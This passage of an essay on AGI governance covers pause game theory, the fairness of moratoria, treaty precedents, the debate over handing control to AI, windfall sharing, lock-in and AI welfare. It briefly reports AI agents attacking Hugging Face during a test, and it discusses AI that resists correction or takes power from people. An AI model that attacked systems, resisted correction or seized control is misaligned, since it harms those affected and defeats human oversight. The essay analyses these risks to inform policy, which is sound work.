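A joint pause becomes stable once C is above about 1.6, and a state should pause even if its rival is racing once C is above about 8.9. If the loser keeps 30% of the value of winning, these thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. A government that thinks losing control would mean extinction could easily put C above 1.6 and so support a moratorium purely out of self-interest.

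This result is a useful reply to people who say that states are doomed to race, but the model's assumptions favour pausing. A state that pauses can still win, and faces no risk if it does, so a pause in the model is more like a slow and perfectly careful programme than a halt. It also sacrifices none of the benefits that a long delay would postpone. The result therefore supports slowing development at least as well as it supports the moratorium in the paper's title. The model also leaves out what governments fear most, which is that another state will promise to pause and then cheat.

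Roussel and colleagues also acknowledge that real races unfold over time and may include more countries, which would probably make a pause harder to sustain. They argue that governments see the danger as increasingly serious, citing expert statements, opinion polls and the safety institutes several countries have set up since late 2023. But at the Security Council in September 2026, the American government refused to consider a pause or a new global body. Its leaders may put C far lower than scientists do, or care more about the next election than about any payoff in the model.

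### Is it fair to freeze the race?

A country that is behind has less to gain from a joint pause. Suppose one state would win 88% of the time if both were equally careful. By the model's formulas, the leader would pause whatever its rival did once C exceeded about 1.4, but the country behind would keep racing until C exceeded about 3.6. Pausing would leave it with a 12% chance of winning, so it has a selfish reason to complain that the rules favour the leader, though the complaint may also be justified.

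The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, is the obvious comparison. It let the five states that had tested nuclear weapons before 1967 keep them for the time being, while everyone else promised not to acquire any. In return, the nuclear powers promised to share peaceful nuclear technology and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. More than fifty years later, all five still have nuclear weapons. In 2017, partly out of frustration with this record, 122 states voted for a separate treaty banning them.

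Scher and colleagues note that 191 states have joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and that people generally credit it with limiting the number of nuclear powers. A country without the bomb gains a lot if its neighbours don't build one either. States will evidently accept an unequal bargain when the alternative is worse, but that doesn't make the bargain fair, and resentment can eventually destroy it. Under a 1922 treaty, Japan accepted three tons of battleships for every five allowed to Britain or the United States, but in 1934 it gave notice that it was leaving.

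The draft agreement on superintelligence is fairer than the nuclear treaty in one respect, since the United States and China would have to stop as well. They would also pay its regular budget. But their companies would keep the strongest existing models, and their governments would control the council. A Brazilian university that wanted to train a medium-sized model in Portuguese would need signatures from both an American and a Chinese inspector, while Brazil would have no right to approve American or Chinese training. Scher and colleagues defend this as reflecting where power lies. That may explain why the two countries would sign, but Brazil would need something in return, such as guaranteed access to existing models and a vote on when to lift the limits.

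### A weapon restricted before it spread

Governments have occasionally restricted a technology before it caused widespread harm. By the mid-1990s, several armies had worked on lasers to permanently blind enemy soldiers, and a Chinese company had offered one for sale. In 1995, states agreed on a protocol that prohibits using or transferring lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness. No army had used them widely in battle, but negotiators could already foresee the injuries they would cause.

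The protocol on blinding lasers is a precedent for acting on foreseeable harm, but a ban on AGI would differ in most other ways. Armies gave up one cruel weapon and kept their other lasers, whereas countries that renounced AGI might give up enormous medical and economic gains. The weapon was also easy to define by its purpose, and a violation would blind some people but not endanger humanity. Scher and colleagues cite the protocol as a precedent for preventing the development of a dangerous technology. But its main article covers use and transfer, and they concede that it does not try to stop anyone from testing such a laser. That would be a serious gap for AGI, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during a test.

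### Four tests for restraint

A halt is necessary only if milder measures would leave too much danger and the halt would reduce it. Embedded evaluators are a milder measure, so a government should prefer them as long as they can tell safe systems from dangerous ones and someone can act on their findings. The case for a moratorium gets stronger as tests get less reliable. A unilateral six-month pause meets this standard if engineers have a particular fault to fix in that time, but probably not if nobody knows how they would use the time.

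To be proportionate, restraint should prevent more harm than it causes, including the harm from enforcing it. Scher and colleagues describe a superintelligence built outside their proposed agreement as "comparable in danger to a mass thermonuclear exchange". They would begin with diplomacy and sanctions but allow states to go further to disrupt such a project. Suppose enforcement carried a 1% chance of a war that killed a billion people, or ten million expected deaths. If the agreement lowered the risk of extinction from 10% to 5%, it would prevent 400 million expected deaths among people alive today. If secret projects continued and the risk fell only to 9.9%, it would prevent eight million, and enforcing it would do more harm than good.

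**Reversibility.** People who impose a halt should be able to end it once they learn it is no longer needed. They need to say what evidence would be enough, name who will judge it, and allow the research that could produce it. A conditional moratorium can pass this test, although the two conditions in the *Statement on Superintelligence* would need much more detail. A lasting ban on AGI fails it, unless there is good reason to think that nobody could ever build AGI safely. Pacing is the easiest to reverse, but if it is too weak to prevent a catastrophe, the harm could be permanent.

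The countries with the most advanced AI create most of the danger, so they should stop first and admit the same inspectors they send to others. Even identical rules would burden countries unequally. A two-year delay means lower profits for an American company and, if AI would have brought better medicine, more deaths in a country with few doctors. If rich countries want that country to accept the delay for everyone's safety, they could pay for some of the doctors it lacks.

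## What should be fixed in advance, and what left to later decision-makers?

A poor country that accepts slower AGI development in return for doctors is relying on a promise that later governments will have to keep. Some promises have to be made before AGI is built, because whoever builds it first will have little reason to make them afterwards. But rules written now will also bind later decision-makers, who will know far more about AI.

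### Can the hard questions wait for a wiser AI?

Some people think we should settle almost nothing in advance except how to make AI safe. They argue that if a superintelligence pursues aims its makers never intended, it will take control, and nobody's plans for sharing wealth or governing space will matter. On this view, if the superintelligence is aligned (does what its makers intend), people can ask it how to share wealth and govern space, and it will solve those problems better than any committee could today.

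MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, accept this reasoning for some problems. A chemist who screens drug candidates by hand this year will achieve little of lasting value if AI can soon screen them much faster. But MacAskill, a philosopher, and Moorhouse recommend starting early if any of these is true:

1. The problem will arrive before an AI that can solve it.
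2. A chance to solve it will disappear before then.
3. The solution takes years however good the advice is, as training officials or ratifying a treaty does.
4. Early work would change when people get superintelligent help, what that help is like, or who has it.

Seizures of power are the clearest example. A president or a chief executive might use moderately capable AI to take over a country. Nobody could then use a later superintelligence to restore the balance of power, because the usurper would control it.

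Good advice also has to reach people in time. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the century after 1925 happening ten times as fast. At that pace, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. A brilliant AI adviser could have helped him only if he already trusted it and knew enough to understand its advice.

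MacAskill and Moorhouse's tests make it easy to call a problem urgent. They think early opportunities to act on concentrated power, digital minds, competition between states and the settlement of space may close, and those issues are most of what anyone might want to defer. Even if an opportunity is about to close, people today may not use it well. For example, MacAskill and Moorhouse want to influence the new outer space agreements they expect by about 2027, because the last important one has lasted nearly 60 years, but a bad agreement might last just as long.

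### Should people hand over control?

Deferring a question to AI could mean asking for its advice or letting it decide. In the autumn of 2026, people in the AI industry began to argue in public about "handover", their term for letting AI decide on the largest scale. Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, attacked a "silent consensus" in the industry that machines will come to run companies and governments. He told an audience in October that people share this view because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). He later published the lecture as *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), presenting it as his own opinion, not OpenAI's.

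Some people support handing control over to AI. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who would let a godlike AI "choose its own direction for itself and for humanity" once people were satisfied that it was aligned. Teslo asks where most of humanity would get to consent. She has estimated that 30–40% of people who work on AI safety support handover, but this was her impression after living in San Francisco for three weeks, not the result of a survey.

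The argument soon became a dispute between companies. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reports that some Anthropic employees think people should hand authority to superintelligent systems in many cases, once it is safe to do so. Amodei has said that society should turn "life-critical" decisions over to AI, but also that people will want to keep control of many other decisions, even if they make them less well than AI would. He has since denied supporting handover. *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (Williams, 2026) argues that his writing and the plainer statements of other Anthropic leaders suggest that he does support it. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Alexandr Wang of Meta, whose companies compete with Anthropic, have both spoken against handover.

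Self-driving cars are a weak precedent for handover, though supporters often compare the two. It makes sense to let the cars drive once they crash less often than people do, because anyone can count the crashes and a legislature can take the cars off the road if the numbers get worse. An AI that directed a whole civilisation would have no comparable record to inspect beforehand, and people might be unable to remove it afterwards.

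Even a very wise AI would not have a right to rule just because it decided well. As Rost explains in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026), the philosopher David Estlund called the inference from expertise to authority the "expert/boss fallacy". Legislators can take power back from a central bank because they can follow roughly what it is doing, but they could not follow an agent that understood them far better than they understood it. Rost also draws on Philip Pettit's view that people are unfree if someone could interfere with them at will, even if that person never does. On that view, people who could not contest the decisions of a perfectly kind AI ruler would still be unfree.

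A defender of handover can reply that "human control" might mean control by a few humans, who could be much crueller than a well-designed machine. That is a reason to spread power widely, but it is hard to say how people could do this and keep it spread. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that every alternative he knows of is worse or would soon collapse, except not building superintelligence at all. Boaz Barak of OpenAI has suggested using aligned AI and close monitoring to keep people in charge. Mowshowitz says this would require limiting the speed of progress, and that Barak doesn't know how to set the limit.

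People might also hand over control without deciding to. If one company lets AI make its decisions and grows faster, its rivals will copy it, and governments may do the same. A law against handing over control would have no single event to prohibit. Lawmakers could instead require that whenever an institution delegates a decision to AI, a named person keeps the power and the means to take it back.

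### Agreeing to share before anyone has won

Waiting for more knowledge usually leads to a better decision. Deciding how to share the gains from AGI may be an exception, because agreement gets harder as people learn who is going to win.

Fairness is one reason to share the benefits of AGI, since everyone bears the risk. Bostrom and colleagues accept this and also recommend "epsilon-magnanimity", a willingness to give at least a tiny share (epsilon is mathematicians' symbol for a very small quantity). If a country became so rich that 0.1% of its income could give everyone on Earth an excellent life, the difference between giving nothing and giving 0.1% would matter enormously, and much more than the difference between giving 1% and 10%. An early agreement should therefore secure a minimum share rather than be delayed by disputes over the exact amount.

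Self-interest also favours an early deal. Suppose two rivals value a share of the gains by its square root, so that a quarter of the gains is worth half as much as all of them. If each has an even chance of winning everything, either would settle for a guaranteed quarter. If one has an 88% chance, it will insist on at least 77%, which leaves the other no more than 23%. If the leader's chance rises to 99%, the other can get at most 2%. Once the leader has won, it has no selfish reason to share anything.

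O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in *The Windfall Clause*, propose that AI companies promise in advance to give away part of any enormous profits. The rate rises with the company's profits as a share of world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. In their example, a company earns $5 trillion in 2060, when world product is $268 trillion:

| Profits as a share of world product | Rate owed | Profits in this band | Payment |
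|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | $268 billion | $0 |
| 0.1–1% | 1% | $2,412 billion | $24 billion |
| 1–10% | 20% | $2,320 billion | $464 billion |
| Over 10% | 50% | None | $0 |

The company owes $488 billion, nearly a tenth of its profits. That would be a very large charitable gift, but only about $50 for each of the ten billion or so people likely to be alive in 2060. The clause would provide a large sum per person only if one company took over much of the economy. A company whose profits reached about 16% of world product would owe 5% of world product, which could pay everyone $40,000 a year in the much larger economy Bostrom and colleagues imagine.

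The payment also depends on how many companies share the profits. Five companies earning $1 trillion each would owe a total of $37 billion, while one company earning $5 trillion would owe $488 billion. A single company could therefore try to lower its payment by splitting up. O'Keefe and colleagues worry about evasion and accept that taxation might be better overall. But a company can sign the clause without waiting for a political majority, and the money can go to people in other countries, whom most tax revenue never reaches.

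Signing was cheap in 2019. O'Keefe and colleagues put the expected cost to a company at about $650 million, assuming a 1% chance that it would ever owe these payments. (At the 10% discount rate they use, the cost is closer to $1 billion if payments start in 2060 and never stop.) If a leading company in 2026 has a 20% chance of owing the same sums from 2036, the expected cost is about $400 billion. The higher cost also weakens their legal argument that directors may make such a promise because it costs shareholders so little at the time.

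OpenAI made a promise of this kind in 2019, when it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment and assigned anything above the cap to its nonprofit parent. When it reorganised in 2025, it dropped the cap and gave the nonprofit a stake of about 26% instead. The nonprofit may earn more from the stake if profits are moderate, but the cap would have given it far more of a windfall.

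### What happened to the seabed

States have tried before to agree on how to share wealth that did not yet exist. In the 1970s many people expected companies to start collecting metal-rich nodules from the deep ocean floor. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, agreed in 1982, declared the seabed beyond national waters "the common heritage of mankind" and set up an International Seabed Authority to manage its minerals. A company seeking to mine had to find enough for two mines and let the Authority reserve half for developing countries or for the Authority's own mining company, and might also have to sell its technology to the Authority's company. Governments had to help pay for that company's first mine, and the Convention limited how much metal anyone could produce.

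President Reagan refused to sign, and Britain and West Germany stayed out too. In 1994 states rewrote the mining rules. They dropped the forced sale of technology, the production limits and the governments' duty to pay for a mine, and they let groups of major economies block decisions in the Authority's council. They kept the common-heritage principle and the reserved sites. Britain and Germany joined, but the American Senate never approved the treaty. Nobody had begun commercial mining by April 2025, when President Trump told officials to speed up permits for American companies to mine in international waters without the Authority.

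In 1982 there was little veil of ignorance because everyone knew which countries had the technology. Those countries saw the detailed terms as costs they would have to pay. The terms also relied on a wrong forecast that mining would soon be lucrative. The general principle lasted, as did an institution that could revise the details. An AI agreement could copt that approach by fixing everyone's right to a minimum share now and leaving the rates until people know how large the gains are. But everyone also knows which countries lead in AI, and the American order suggests that a country may keep a promise to share only until the resource becomes valuable.

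### Can one generation bind the next?

In 1789 Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living", meaning that each generation may use it but has no right to bind the next. He worked out from mortality tables that half of the adults alive at any time would be dead within about 19 years, and concluded that every constitution and law should lapse after that long. Madison replied that the living also inherit what the dead built, sometimes with borrowed money, and that a country whose laws kept lapsing would be in constant turmoil.

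AGI could make the problem much worse through lock-in, where present choices, values or power relations become very hard for later people to change. Regimes have usually weakened eventually because rulers die and their officials change their minds. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe how a regime could save a copy of a perfectly loyal AI and keep replacing its workforce with fresh copies. Two states could build machines to enforce a treaty permanently, even if both came to regret it. Longer lives would have a similar effect. If medicine held everyone's yearly risk of death at 0.07%, as Bostrom supposes, half of the adults who made a law would still be alive 990 years later, so under Jefferson's proposal laws would lapse only about once a millennium.

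Being sure of one's values is not a good enough reason to make them permanent, because people have often been sure and wrong. The American constitution of 1787 barred any amendment before 1808 that would have let Congress ban the import of slaves. With the means that MacAskill and Moorhouse describe, the framers could have made that restriction permanent.

Keeping the future open still requires some firm rules, such as one that forbids a government to cancel elections. Germany's constitution puts human dignity and the basic principles of democracy beyond amendment, but it also says that it will lapse when the German people freely adopt a new one. That seems a sensible model for AI, because developers cannot leave every question of value undecided. Before an AI works for a government, somebody has to decide what it should do if the president gives an order that may break the constitution.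 An AI that accepts any correction from its owner could help the owner stage a coup, while one that resists correction might keep its makers' mistakes forever. One possible solution is to let people change an AI's values only when several independent bodies agree.

### Who can speak for people not yet born?

Future people cannot vote, and if everyone who might ever live could, they would outvote the living. Some countries have appointed an official to speak for them. Israel's parliament created a commissioner for future generations in 2001, who could ask for time to comment on bills, but it let the post lapse after one term. Wales has had a commissioner since 2016 who can review public bodies and make recommendations but cannot block decisions. In 2015, the Japanese town of Yahaba instead asked some residents to draw up plans as if they were living in 2060.

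An official who speaks for future people is accountable only to those alive now, who can abolish her job, as the Israeli case shows. She also has to guess what future people will want. Both sides of the dispute about AGI could cite their interests, since they need humanity to survive but might also be glad of an early cure for ageing. It is safer to assume only that they will want to exist and to be able to change what they inherit. That suggests limiting her job to objecting to decisions that later people could not undo, delaying them for a fixed time, and requiring a public answer. A veto would go too far, because a single pessimist could then block every such decision.

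### Minds that might matter

Some of those absent from today's decisions may not be human. In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues argued that there is a realistic possibility that, in the near future, some AI systems will be conscious or will pursue their own goals in a way that matters morally. They did not claim that any existing system met either condition. They asked companies to acknowledge the issue, start assessing their systems for relevant features, and prepare policies for treating them with appropriate concern.

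Bostrom and colleagues explain why waiting for certainty could be a serious mistake. Developers may accidentally create minds that can suffer, because training can produce large numbers of half-finished agents. These minds would have no faces or voices to arouse sympathy, and they would be cheap to copy, so a company could cause a lot of suffering before anyone thought to look for it.

Sceptics think that planning for AI interests would do harm. In an August 2025 essay, Mustafa Suleyman, then chief executive of Microsoft AI, wrote that there was no evidence that current systems were conscious. He feared that people would believe they had feelings anyway and campaign for their rights, and he urged companies not to build AI that seems conscious. This is good advice if such systems feel nothing, but if some of them do feel something, training them not to show it would hide the problem. What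 a system says about itself is poor evidence either way, because, as MacAskill and Moorhouse point out, companies have commercial reasons to make AI companions act as if they have feelings and to make AI workers deny having any.

The sceptics are on firmer ground about rights. MacAskill and Moorhouse favour research into legal protections, but they warn that some rights would make it easier for AI to take power from people, and that concern for AI welfare could rule out some methods of controlling it. Votes would be especially hard to take back, because the new voters could vote to keep them. (Bostrom and colleagues mention one partial remedy, which is to make a mind that copies itself divide its vote among the copies.)

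A company can take some precautions without first settling whether its systems have interests. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it releases for at least as long as the company exists. Storage is cheap, and keeping the weights lets later decision-makers act if they conclude that they owe an old model something, or delete it if they conclude that it never had any interests.

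### Sorting the decisions

These cases suggest asking whether later people could undo a decision without intolerable hardship, and who will live with the results without having had a say. Governments can make reversible decisions now, as long as someone represents the people who have no say and the decision comes up for review. They should not make irreversible decisions when many of the people affected have no say, and they should stop anyone else from making them first.

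| Decision | Can later people undo it? | Who is mostly absent? | What to do now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee everyone a minimum share of the gains | Yes, but hard to introduce later | Countries without AI companies | Fix the minimum, leave the rates open |
| Keep the weights of old models | Yes | AI systems that may have interests | Keep them |
| Give AI systems votes | Probably not | Later generations | Wait, and pay for research |
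| Send probes to settle other stars | No | Later generations and most countries | Forbid it until there is wide agreement |
| Give AI final authority over governments | No | Nearly everyone | Forbid it |

The test needs an exception for cases where waiting also has irreversible effects. If nobody agrees to share the gains before AGI arrives, the winner may keep them for good, so the minimum share should be fixed early. Delaying AGI also causes deaths, which are irreversible, but the patients it harms can at least argue their case today.

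A decision can also be reversible in law but permanent in practice. A hospital that lets AI run its wards may keep the right to take the work back, but after ten years it may employ nobody who knows how to do it. The surest way to check whether the staff could take over is to switch the system off for a day now and then, while some of them still remember the job.
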